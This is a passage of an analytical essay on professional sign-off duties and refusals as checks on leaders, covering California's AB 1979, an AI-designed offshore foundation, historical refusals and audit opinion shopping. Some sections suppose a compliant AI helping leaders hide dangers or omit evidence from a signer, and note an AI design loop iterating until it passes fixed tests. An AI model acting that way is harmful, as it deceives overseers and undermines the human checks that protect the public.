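A physician's duty resembles the attorney's duty of reasonable inquiry, but it applies to each patient individually. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that state law requires "an appropriate prior examination" and a medical reason before a physician prescribes. The physician must also meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful physician would do in the same circumstances. The examination need not be in person or in real time if that standard permits, and physicians may use AI.

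An earlier version of AB 1979, a bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association, would have prohibited AI from replacing a clinician's professional judgment. After strong opposition, the legislature replaced that prohibition with two duties, which the Medical Board described in May. Hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices would have had to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output.

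The California Hospital Association called the duty to ensure such things "structurally unenforceable" because it fell on the hospital rather than on the clinician whose judgment was at issue. The objection has some force, since a hospital can record that a physician opened a file and clicked a button but can't observe whether the physician thought about the case.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that in July the legislature removed the ban on decisions based solely on AI. The legislature also rewrote the duty about judgment, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires a facility to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. The California Hospital Association, which had opposed the bill unless amended, now lists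 itself as neutral in its *Bill Tracker* (2026).

A physician who could reject any AI recommendation but never reads one has kept the ability to exercise judgment without exercising it. The new wording protects a physician who wants to refuse a recommendation, since a clinic that disciplined people for overriding its software would have trouble showing that it took reasonable steps. It does little about a physician who doesn't bother to exercise judgment.

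The legislature also dropped a provision in the April version that would have made violations a form of unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. The enacted section refers physicians to their licensing boards and lets boards seek injunctions against unlicensed practice. It sets no penalty for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps, though other laws may.

Under AB 1979, a facility still may not use AI to direct or supervise unlicensed staff in clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or let AI "independently perform" those functions. A California clinic therefore could not copy the later stages of Utah's acne pilot, in which the AI sends prescriptions to the pharmacy before any physician has seen them.

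Batch approval is a harder case that the statute doesn't mention. Suppose that Larkmoor's California clinic shows a physician a list of 300 prescriptions that its AI has drafted, with one button to approve them all. (Physicians at the insurer Cigna reportedly rejected claims in bulk in a similar way.) The clinic would argue that the AI had not acted independently, because a physician approved every prescription and could have opened any of the 300 files. Both arguments are at least plausible under the wording of AB 1979. The older duty to examine each patient appropriately is a better basis for stopping the practice, but the clinic might reply that the AI's questionnaire was the examination. The deleted ban on decisions based solely on AI output would have ruled out that reply.

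### Looking hard and looking in the right place

The standards differ in what a signer must examine as well as in how much effort they require. A signer who works hard may therefore still be examining something that has little to do with the harm.

| Signer | What the signer must do | What the signer must look into |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying officer | Review the report and draw on his or her own knowledge | Whether the report is materially accurate, and whether the company's controls work |
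| Attorney | Make a reasonable inquiry, and in California verify each citation | Whether the paper has a basis in law and fact, and whether its purpose is improper |
| Physician | Examine the patient appropriately | Whether this patient has a medical reason for this drug |
| Audit partner | Supervise the team and review its work | Whether error or fraud has made the accounts materially misleading |
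| Engineer | Control the work throughout | Whether the design is sound and protects public safety |

Only the attorney's standard expressly covers the client's motives. Under Rule 11, the signer certifies that a paper does not serve an improper purpose, such as harassment, and California's version has a similar clause. If Larkmoor asked an attorney to sue five union organizers in one week, the attorney would have to consider why. Larkmoor's engineer could know the warehouse's structure in detail and still have no duty to ask what the warehouse was for.

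So the engineer's standard is the most demanding of the five, but it is also among the least likely to reveal a leader's intentions. It is most useful as a check when the structure itself is dangerous, for instance because a chief executive told the AI to save steel and it used too little.

### A wind-turbine foundation designed by AI

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, August 2026) offers a good test of these standards. The paper describes a system that designed the floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A language model decides what to do at each step, and conventional engineering software performs the calculations.

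The system first turns written requirements into a specification. It then searches for a layout by removing simulated steel where stress is low and adding it where stress is high. After enlarging the layout to suit the turbine, it adjusts the thickness and diameter of the steel tubes and simulates wind and waves acting on the whole structure. When a calculation fails or a limit is exceeded, the system changes something and tries again without asking anyone. Finally, it produces drawings and a report, and an automated reviewer gives the design a score out of 100.

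The chosen design needed 8.1 percent less steel per megawatt than TuQiang, a 20-megawatt foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. The team submitted the chosen design to the China Classification Society, which checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules. Its human experts raised three rounds of questions, first about the overall concept and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. The team responded with further analyses and revised the design, and the society granted approval in principle.

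"Certifiable" here refers to approval in principle, which means that the concept meets the relevant rules and can proceed to detailed design, but doesn't give permission to build. The system produces no welding plans or inspection schedules, and Yu and colleagues say humans remain entirely responsible for detailed design and construction. They also say some effects, such as breaking waves slamming into the structure, ultimately need physical tests or extremely expensive simulation.

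The society's approval gives only limited support to their claim that the automated reviewer faithfully predicts regulators' judgment, because they submitted only one design, the highest-scoring one. Nobody knows how often the society would have rejected other designs that passed the automated review. Steel use and cost make up 55 percent of the score, and fatigue life only 15 percent, though the system checks strength and stability separately.

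Suppose the same system fills in the missing details, and an American engineer with no earlier involvement in the project then receives the finished design and the complete computer records. Could she lawfully seal the design?

If engineers only had to make a reasonable inquiry before signing, she could probably sign. The records include the input files for every calculation, so she could rerun the important ones, question the assumptions about waves and soil, and send the design back if the answers were poor. The Chinese experts did something similar. It's debatable how many weeks she would need, but that standard wouldn't require her to have been involved from the start.

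The auditor's standard would be harder for her to meet. An audit partner who arrived after the team had finished could review its work but could not have directed it. To meet the standard, she would have had to approve the plan, specify what the system should bring to her attention, and follow the difficult parts as they arose. This would have taken little of her time, and a developer who knew the rule could easily have hired her a few months earlier.

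She could not seal it under the responsible charge standard. The National Society of Professional Engineers does not count this kind of after-the-fact review as responsible charge, and North Carolina's rule requires authority over work in progress. States often let a successor take over when the original engineer dies or leaves, but the successor generally has to redo or recheck enough of the work to make it their own. She might be able to do the same here, but she would lose much of the time the AI had saved.

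An engineer who joined at the beginning would have a better case. The system has an optional interface that lets an expert inspect the results between phases, change priorities or freeze part of the design. If she wrote the requirements, verified the site data and approved each phase before the next began, she could reasonably claim to have controlled the main decisions. Between approvals, though, the system might have loosened a numerical tolerance or abandoned a layout on its own. Those can be engineering decisions, and a board would have to decide whether setting the rules for them in advance counts as direct control.

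Yu and colleagues want the human engineer who submits a design to remain ultimately accountable for it, but they leave her intervention optional. An engineer who skipped it would bear all the blame for a structure she had never been in a position to change.

### Work too complex for a person to reproduce

North Carolina's guideline requires engineers to be able to reproduce AI output independently of "any AI program", which still lets them use ordinary engineering software. Engineers already rely on such software to calculate the stresses in a modern offshore structure, since nobody does that by hand. Whether they could meet the requirement for a design like this depends largely on what they have to reproduce.

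With that software, an engineer could recalculate whether the finished foundation floats upright, bears its loads and resists fatigue, but she could not reliably repeat the search that found it, because the language model's choices vary from run to run. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeated runs with fixed software settings for regulatory submissions. But two human teams with the same brief wouldn't produce the same foundation either, and no board has treated that as a reason to distrust them. The sensible reading of the guideline is that an engineer must be able to reproduce the evidence that a design works.

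On that reading, an engineer can be in responsible charge of a fairly complex design, because checking a design is often much easier than coming up with it. For example, an engineer who could not have thought of the layout can still discover that one of its joints will crack.

Checking may not always be enough. The system kept changing its design until it passed a fixed set of tests, so a pass is less reassuring than it would be for a design that wasn't made to pass them. Any remaining weakness is likely to be something nobody thought to test. An engineer who took part earlier would know more about what the tests left out.

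The engineer's tools may also stop being independent of the AI whose work she is checking. Today she can check a foundation design with software that people wrote and that other projects have used. If AI later writes the simulation software, chooses the load cases and explains the results, rerunning the calculation will mostly show that the AI's outputs are consistent with each other.

The last problem is that a leader may deliberately hide a danger from the signer. A developer who wanted to hide a dangerous cost cut could tell a compliant AI to find a design that passed every standard check. Someone on a human design team given the same order might have objected or warned the engineer. With the AI, she would have only the design and whatever records the developer chose to hand over. That is a reason to give her control of the inputs from the start, as North Carolina does.

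Professional bodies are already moving towards rules that more engineers could meet. NCEES asks for independent checks and verifiable results but doesn't mention reproduction. In Europe, *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues, advises engineers to approve only work that they "understand sufficiently and can justify". For high-risk uses, including formal sign-off, it also recommends verification, a clear trail back to the source data and an independent review.

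"Sufficiently" is vague, and a client in a hurry will interpret it loosely. But a rule that required engineers to do the impossible might be worse. Many would seal the plans anyway, hope nobody asked them to reproduce anything, and get used to signing statements they knew were untrue. A workable rule would let engineers rely on AI to find a design, but require them to set the requirements, control the data, approve the design at fixed stages, and confirm the critical results with tools the AI did not supply.

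Some designs will fail even that test because nobody can independently confirm the critical results. Responsible charge then gives the engineer a lawful reason to refuse to sign without proving that anything is wrong. Developers who lose valuable projects because of this power will probably ask legislatures to remove it.

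## When one person's refusal stops an organization

An engineer with a lawful reason to refuse to seal a building's plans may still fail to stop its construction. If an engineer refused on Monday to seal the plans for Larkmoor Health's warehouse, the company might have another engineer's seal on them by Friday. Whether a refusal stops the project depends partly on the rules about who may sign and on what other people do next.

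In the strict sense, a signer refuses by withholding a requested signature while still holding the sign-off role. Someone who only objects tells the leader that the plan is wrong but does not withhold the signature, and may later sign. Someone who resigns gives up the power to withhold the signature and leaves a vacancy that the leader can try to fill with a more willing signer. People with no sign-off role can still report a plan to a regulator or a newspaper, but that stops nothing until those outsiders act. One person often does several of these things in a row, and accounts of famous refusals tend not to distinguish them.

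A refusal stops an act by itself only if four conditions hold:

1. The law makes the signature necessary.
2. Nothing happens unless somebody signs.
3. No superior can sign instead, or order another subordinate to sign.
4. The refusal comes before the act.

The second condition can fail even where a signature seems essential. Under California's Permit Streamlining Act, some development applications count as approved if the agency misses its deadline, so an official who delays may help the developer. The third condition failed for President Nixon's attorney general in 1973, because the president could turn to the next official in line until he reached Robert Bork, who complied. The fourth fails in the later stages of Utah's acne pilot, where a physician sees the prescriptions only after the pharmacy does.

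### Challenger, 1986

On January 27, 1986, Allan McDonald was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would be too stiff to hold back hot gas, and they recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees. On a conference call, NASA managers disputed the engineers' data. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled the engineers and recommended launching.

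NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing, and it was McDonald's job to sign it. He refused, although he believed he was risking his career, as he recalled in an interview published by KPBS (2021). Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president in Utah, signed instead and faxed the document to NASA. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

McDonald's refusal came early enough to stop the launch, but NASA's procedures, not the law, required the signature, and his superiors could sign in his place. The burden of proof had also shifted during the evening. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, later testified that he and his colleagues had felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

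The replacement signature also helped hide the dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that William Lucas, who ran NASA's propulsion centre, said he had relied on the document the vice president signed. The Los Angeles Times (1986) also reported that at least three key NASA officials never knew Thiokol had first advised against launching. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

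McDonald achieved more by telling outsiders, though only after the crew had died. When a NASA official glossed over the engineers' opposition at a closed hearing, McDonald raised his hand and told the commission about the written recommendation, according to an NPR report carried by GPB.

### The surveillance program, March 2004

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications and data about them without court orders. He renewed the authorization roughly every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified its form and legality. The 2009 *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program*, by five inspectors general, describes the program's history. John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who advised on the program until he left in May 2003. Other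 lawyers then reviewed it and concluded that the law did not support parts of it.

Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care when the March 2004 renewal came due, and his deputy, James Comey, was exercising his powers. Comey refused to certify the renewal. On March 10 the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and another senior aide, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature, and he refused too. The next day President Bush renewed the program with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's.

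Comey and his colleagues said they could not certify the program as lawful because they had found no adequate legal basis for part of it. The White House argued that the president's constitutional powers as commander in chief gave him enough authority, and that letting the program lapse would put lives at risk. On the day Bush signed, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people.

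No statute required the certification, so the refusal did not stop the program by itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reported that Bush changed course after Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, threatened to resign. Other senior officials were also close to leaving. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, quoted in emptywheel's blog post *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013), Bush withdrew the authority to collect Internet metadata in bulk (records of who contacted whom and when) on March 19, and the NSA stopped a week later. Government lawyers immediately began looking for another legal basis, and a secret court approved one that July. The refusal therefore led to court approval of the collection, not a permanent end to it.

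### The Adams case, February 2025

In September 2024 federal prosecutors charged Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, with bribery and fraud. The case would continue unless a government attorney signed a motion to dismiss it and a judge agreed. On February 10, 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered the prosecutors in Manhattan to file that motion. Danielle Sassoon, who led those prosecutors, refused in a letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi and then resigned.

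Bove said the case should be dismissed because it interfered with Adams's re-election campaign, kept Adams from giving his full attention to illegal immigration and violent crime, and looked improper because of the previous U.S. attorney's conduct. He wrote that the department had not assessed the strength of the evidence. Sassoon considered the evidence strong, and said that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered Adams's help with immigration enforcement in return for dismissal. Adams's lawyer denied offering a trade.

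Bove moved the case to the department's Public Integrity Section in Washington, where more lawyers resigned rather than file the motion. By February 14 at least seven prosecutors had quit. That day Bove told the section's remaining lawyers that he needed someone to sign. Edward Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, agreed, reportedly to protect his colleagues from being fired, and Antoinette Bacon, a supervisor, signed with him. Bove argued the motion in court himself, and no rule barred him from signing it alone.

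Judge Dale Ho dismissed the case in April but barred the government from bringing the charges again. He wrote that the arrangement "smacks of a bargain" but acknowledged that he could not force the department to prosecute. Sassoon did not get the prosecution she wanted. But she and the others had put their reasons in writing, which helped expose the supposed bargain, and Ho's ruling meant that nobody could use the threat of renewed charges to control the mayor.

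### The Comey indictment, September 2025

James Comey, who had refused to certify the surveillance program, was the defendant in the fourth case. Judge Cameron McGowan Currie set out its history in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025). Erik Siebert, who led the federal prosecutors in eastern Virginia, had reportedly told senior officials that he doubted the case against Comey was viable. He had similar doubts about a case against Letitia James, New York's attorney general. Siebert left on September 19, 2025, telling colleagues he was resigning, though President Trump wrote that he had fired him. Currie's account doesn't show Siebert refusing to sign a particular document, so his objection and departure don't quite amount to a refusal.

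Trump publicly demanded action against Comey and James, whom he called "guilty as hell". Within two days Bondi had appointed Lindsey Halligan, a former White House aide who had never prosecuted a case. On September 25 Halligan went before a grand jury alone. The jurors rejected one of three proposed counts and approved two, which accused Comey of making false statements to Congress and obstructing a congressional proceeding. Only Halligan signed the indictment for the government, five days before the deadline for bringing the charges.

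Currie dismissed the indictment that November. She held that Bondi's power to fill the vacancy had lasted only 120 days and had passed to the district's judges in May. Bondi had tried to fix this by retroactively giving Halligan a different post and ratifying her signature. Currie replied that accepting that would let the government send "any private citizen off the street" to obtain an indictment and then approve it afterwards.

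Federal rules require "an attorney for the government" to sign an indictment, but Currie noted that courts often treat a faulty signature as a technical defect. The more serious problem was that Halligan had also presented the case alone.

The Justice Department appealed. According to Law & Crime's *DOJ refuses to take 'strong medicine,' slams 'paperwork mistake' ends of Comey*, its lawyers argue in their brief that Bondi at worst cited the wrong statute, that this made no difference to the grand jury, and that she could have appointed Halligan as a special attorney with the same power to sign. Comey answers that the government cannot prosecute through someone with no right to exercise its authority, even if it could have appointed her another way, according to Law & Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report*. He and James deny the charges and call the prosecutions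 political revenge, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump* (2026).

At the appeals court hearing on September 15, 2026, two of the three judges appeared to agree that the faulty appointment invalidated both indictments (Foretek, 2026, *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*). The appeal was still undecided at the end of November (IBTimes UK, *Trump DOJ Chief Vows 'We Will Not Back Down' but No Major*). Even if the department wins, Comey will argue that the time limit has expired. A refusal may therefore need to last only until a deadline passes, but Siebert's departure delayed the indictment by only six days.

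### What the refusals had in common

| Case | Who refused | Did the law require the signature? | Who signed instead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Allan McDonald | No, NASA's procedures did | Joe Kilminster, a vice president at the same company | NASA launched, and seven people died |
| Surveillance program, 2004 | James Comey and John Ashcroft | No, it was White House practice | Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel | The program continued, but threatened resignations led the president to change it |
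| Adams, 2025 | Danielle Sassoon and other prosecutors | Yes, but another authorized government attorney could sign | Edward Sullivan and Antoinette Bacon | A judge dismissed the case and barred the charges from being brought again |
| Comey, 2025 | Nobody on record; Erik Siebert raised doubts and left | Yes, with the same latitude | Lindsey Halligan | A judge dismissed the indictment; the appeal is undecided |

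In all four cases, a superior could sign instead or find someone else who would. The cases are therefore good evidence about refusals that aren't legally binding, but weak evidence about refusals that are.

A binding refusal can stop an organization from acting. In February 2006 a federal judge allowed California to execute Michael Morales only under conditions that required medical professionals to take part. Two anesthesiologists withdrew hours beforehand, and the prison could not find another licensed professional willing to inject the drug before the warrant expired at midnight. California has not executed anyone since, though later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium account for much of that. The refusals stopped the execution because the judge's order reserved the injection for people the warden could not command, and Morales would live if none of them agreed to do it.

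### What signers risk either way

The penalty for signing something false is often large but unlikely, while the loss from refusing is smaller and nearly certain. Suppose Larkmoor's chief executive asks the chief financial officer to certify accounts she knows are false. If she refuses, she will lose her job and about $900,000 in pay before she finds a comparable job. If she signs, she has a 10 percent chance of being convicted, and she would give up $6 million to avoid a conviction.

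The expected penalty for signing is 10 percent of $6 million, or $600,000. That is less than $900,000, so if she cared about nothing else, she would sign. She would refuse only if she thought the chance of conviction was above 15 percent.

Most people do care about something else. Suppose she would also give up $1 million to prevent the fraud. If refusing has a 50 percent chance of preventing it, signing costs her another $500,000 in expectation. The total is $1.1 million, and she refuses. But if the company could easily replace her, so that the chance was only 10 percent, the total would be $700,000 and she would sign.

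Professional identity can lead her to refuse even when she expects a replacement to sign. An accountant who sees herself as someone who doesn't sign false accounts suffers a loss if she signs, even if nobody finds out and refusing would have changed nothing. If avoiding that loss is worth $400,000 to her, signing costs her $1.1 million even when a replacement is waiting, so she refuses. Hagan Scotten, a prosecutor on the Adams case, seems to have reasoned this way. In his resignation letter, he predicted that Bove would eventually find someone to file the motion, but wrote that "it was never going to be me".

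Some people risk much more than others by refusing. Sassoon and Scotten had both clerked at the Supreme Court and could expect good offers elsewhere. McDonald had four children and a career in rocket boosters, an industry with few employers. Legal protection can reduce the risk but tends to arrive slowly. Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor and James Comey's daughter, waited more than a year for a judge to rule that the Justice Department had fired her unlawfully, according to KSL's *Trump administration's firing of prosecutor Maurene Comey was unlawful, judge rules*. She had not refused to sign anything, but someone who refused and later sued might wait as long.

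Leaders can also ask someone who objects to think in a different role. McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had asked for Lund to join the conference call because the launch should be "an engineering decision not program management". When the managers conferred, one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had supported his engineers until then, changed his vote.

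Professional duty also does not always clearly require refusal. Bove accused Sassoon of breaking her oath by putting her own judgment above the policy of an elected administration, while her defenders thought the oath required her to refuse. A rule that lets signers stop a corrupt order will sometimes let them stop a legitimate one, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened.

### The refusals nobody sees

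Leaders seldom ask for approval they expect a signer to refuse, because the request would fail and still leave a witness and perhaps a written record. People generally adjust what they attempt to what they think others will accept, a pattern the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. So where a veto works well, there may be almost no refusals to observe.

Suppose chief executives want to falsify their accounts on 100 occasions, and auditors would refuse to sign on 90 of them. If the executives could predict every refusal, they would ask only the 10 auditors who would agree. An observer would see 10 false reports and no refusals, and might conclude that auditors never refuse, even though the veto had prevented 90 frauds. If the executives failed to foresee 10 of the refusals, they would ask 20 auditors, and half would refuse. The veto would still have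 prevented 90 frauds, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of how well the veto works.

If signers never refuse, the check may be strong enough that leaders don't propose what a signer would reject, or the signers may be rubber-stamping. To tell which, a researcher would need evidence of what leaders wanted but never asked for, such as drafts they withdrew or a change in what companies propose after a lenient signer replaces a strict one. This evidence is rare, and people on both sides have reasons to overstate it.

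Famous refusals are also a biased sample, because they tend to occur when a leader misjudged the signer or believed someone else would sign. All four cases fit that description, which may make signers look weaker than they are. But this bias doesn't justify assuming that signers deterred many other plans, since a chief executive who never asks the auditor to approve false accounts may just be honest.

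A leader who foresees a refusal can also weaken the check by choosing whom to ask. For the surveillance program's first year and a half, its legal justification rested heavily on the advice of one lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo. The White House restricted access to the program, and whatever its reasons, no colleague in that office could question Yoo's conclusions until he left. Leaders may also hire willing signers from outside the organization.

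### A signer without colleagues

The surveillance case depended most on other people's willingness to refuse. The White House replaced Comey's signature within a day, but it could not easily replace the leadership of the Justice Department and the FBI in an election year. The inspectors general wrote in the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* that the dispute had brought several senior officials to the brink of resignation. The president could probably have accepted Comey's resignation if no one else had been ready to resign.

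In the Comey prosecution, career prosecutors had advised against bringing charges, and none appeared with Halligan before the grand jury or signed the indictment with her. Their absence mattered because the indictment might well have survived if one lawfully appointed prosecutor had done both. In Los Angeles, another judge found that the top federal prosecutor, Bill Essayli, was also serving unlawfully. The judge disqualified Essayli from overseeing two cases but left the indictments standing. An appeals court has since paused the disqualification while the Supreme Court considers a related case from Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court temporarily pauses order disqualifying L.A.’s top federal prosecutor* (2026).

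Sassoon's colleagues could not save the Adams prosecution, but their resignations made it much harder to dismiss her as one disgruntled employee. McDonald's colleagues had given him the evidence about cold O-rings and could confirm his account afterwards, but they could not stop his superiors from signing. Even the anesthesiologists in the Morales case succeeded partly because no other professional came forward that night.

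If compliant AI had done the staff work, much of this support would have disappeared. A president could renew a surveillance program without worrying that analysts or lawyers would leave. An inexperienced loyalist could get competent help with an indictment after every career prosecutor had declined, although the law would still require a properly authorized human to present it. If a booster company told its AI to make the best case for launching, the person who had to sign might be given a case that left out the O-rings.

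Standing alone may also make people less willing to refuse. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The subjects went along with the group about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along about three-quarters less often. It isn't clear that people yield to a group of AI systems in the same way, but a signer whose AI staff all recommend approval would have no human colleague supporting a refusal.

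A lone signer would therefore depend much more on the four conditions. A refusal that meets all four blocks the act even if nobody else in the organization supports it. But if leaders can lawfully bypass the refusal, it is little more than an objection, because there are no colleagues who might resign, refuse or testify.

Auditors come closer to meeting them than the signers in the four cases did, because no executive at the client can sign the audit opinion or order someone at the audit firm to do so. American auditing standards also require a second reviewer from outside the engagement team to examine the main judgments and approve the report before the firm releases it. If the engagement partner on Larkmoor's audit refused to accept invented revenue, the audit firm could assign another partner, but the reviewer would still have to approve the report. However, Larkmoor could dismiss the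 whole audit firm.

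## How easily a refusing signer is replaced

A company can't order its outside auditor to sign, but it can hire another one. The same is true of most engineers, attorneys and prescribers, who sell their services in a market. Inside a hierarchy, a superior can often sign in place of a subordinate who refuses, as happened before the Challenger launch. When the signer is outside the hierarchy, the seventh premise, that nobody will be able to bypass the refusal, depends on how many other people could lawfully sign and whether they would all refuse.

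### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose each eligible signer would refuse a request with probability r, independently of the others, and a leader can ask n of them. The chance that all of them refuse is rⁿ. If r is 0.9, that chance is 90 percent for one signer, 35 percent for ten and 0.5 percent for fifty. So even a profession in which nine in ten members would refuse offers very little protection against a leader who can ask fifty of them.

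It is unrealistic to assume that signers decide independently, because members of a profession share training, rules and gossip, and some requests are so plainly wrong that everyone refuses them. Let q be the probability of such a request, and suppose that signers decide independently on all other requests, as before. The probability that every signer refuses is then q + (1 − q) × rⁿ.

| Signers asked (r = 0.9) | q = 0 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
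|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 54% | 74% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% | 60% |

The chance that everyone refuses never falls below q, however many people the leader asks. With fifty signers available, that chance depends almost entirely on q and hardly at all on how strict the typical signer is.

Shared norms raise q, particularly if a profession teaches all its members the same clear rule. Publicity raises it too, since nobody who signs a notorious document can later claim not to have understood it. Discipline gives even an unscrupulous member a reason to refuse, if a board is likely to find out and revoke the licence. But none of this helps much if the signer can't tell that the request is forbidden.

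The simple formula ignores differences between signers, which makes it overstate the chance that they all refuse. If 49 of fifty engineers would never seal an unsafe plan and one always would, the average refusal rate is 98 percent, and the formula gives a 36 percent chance that all fifty refuse. The true chance is zero, and a leader who knows which engineer would seal the plan has to ask only that one.

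It is too pessimistic in another respect, because it leaves out what people do after refusing. Suppose r is 0.9 and one refuser in five tells a regulator, who stops the plan. Out of 100 requests, 10 would produce a signature, 18 would produce a report, and 72 would produce neither, so the leader would ask someone else. Even with an unlimited supply of people to ask, the leader would get a signature before a report only 10 times in 28, or about 36 percent of the time.

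### Companies that shop for an audit opinion

Accounting researchers have studied the replacement of refusing signers for decades under the name "opinion shopping". The opinion companies most want to avoid is usually a warning of substantial doubt that they will survive the coming year.

Testing whether opinion-shopping works requires comparing the opinion a company received with the one it would have received from the auditor it did not choose, which nobody observes. Comparing its opinions before and after a switch isn't enough, because a company in decline may get a warning from both its old and new auditors, yet still have improved its odds of avoiding one by switching. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used British data to estimate the missing opinions statistically.

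*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to American companies between 1996 and 1998. Companies tended to dismiss their auditors when the existing firm was more likely than a new one to give an unfavourable opinion. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of dismissals. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others did, and by then a company would have had a better idea of what its auditor was going to write.

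Later rules don't seem to have ended opinion shopping. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 through 2012, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Troubled companies could still find an audit firm that was less likely to raise alarms, and shopping was associated with lower audit quality and more reporting failures. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) points out that a company can also shop by keeping its current auditor, if that auditor is the one most open to influence.

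A company may find it harder to get a better audit opinion by changing partners than by changing firms. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies got better opinions by changing audit firms, but found no evidence that they did so by changing partners within the same firm. Earlier research had found that companies in China could get better opinions by changing partners. The Spanish result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that partners at the same firm may hold to the same view of a client, but the client can still change firms.

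All of this evidence concerns judgments on which honest auditors can disagree, such as whether a company will last another year. The freedom to change auditors protects a company from one who is too pessimistic. But if a signer is asked to approve invented revenue, q should be a good deal higher. So the research shows that companies can find a more lenient signer, but it doesn't show that they can easily find a corrupt one.

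The number of available auditors also depends on the company's size. Four firms audit nearly all of the largest American companies. If one of them refuses and another is ineligible because it sells the company other services, the company has two left to ask. Small companies can choose from hundreds of firms.

### BF Borgers and its 369 clients

A company needs only one firm among those hundreds that doesn't check. In May 2024 the SEC charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, over audits and reviews included in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023 (SEC 2024). The firm had 369 clients whose filings relied on its work in that period. According to the SEC's order, at least 75 percent of those filings included work that did not meet the required standards.

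On the owner's instructions, staff copied the previous year's working papers and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place, and approvals by Borgers and a second reviewer of work they had not reviewed. Auditing standards require the second reviewer's approval, and the firm had invented it.

BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

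The case shows how many companies one bad signer can serve. Even if 99 percent of audit firms were scrupulous, a company determined to find a lax auditor would have little trouble if the remaining firms could each take on several hundred clients. The case doesn't prove opinion shopping, because the SEC did not accuse the clients of choosing the firm for its laxity, and many may have chosen it because it was cheap.

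MarketBeat's *Massive fraud charges laid at the door of audit firm BF Borgers* (2024) reported within days of the charges that Trump Media & Technology Group, the firm's best-known client, had moved to another auditor, Semple, Marchal & Cooper. The SEC had barred BF Borgers; the firm had not refused to sign, and a new auditor still has to do the audit. But the switch suggests that even a company in an awkward position can find a willing firm quickly.

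### Done and the clinicians who would not prescribe

The telehealth company Done sold monthly subscriptions that gave patients easy access to Adderall, a stimulant used to treat ADHD. Only licensed clinicians could prescribe it, so in principle each could refuse. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted the founder, Ruthia He, and the clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to commit health care fraud.

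The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) reports that the company fired or didn't hire clinicians who objected, and paid up to $60,000 a month to those who signed. Some clinical leaders warned of legal consequences. When one prescriber raised legal concerns, Brody, the clinical president, told her to prescribe anyway and not to worry about going to jail.

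Patients could also get around a refusal. Done offered "second opinions" to people who complained that a clinician had denied them the drug, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's release *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2025). Second opinions normally protect patients from a doctor's mistake, but these complaints came from customers Done wanted to keep, and it had already removed many of the clinicians likely to agree with the one who refused.

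Done didn't need to persuade the typical clinician. Suppose that 60 out of 100 applicants would refuse to prescribe on its terms. The company could drop all 60 and give the other 40 more patients, and the number of prescriptions would barely change. Every refusal made the remaining group more compliant, whereas a refusal that alerts colleagues to a problem makes them less compliant.

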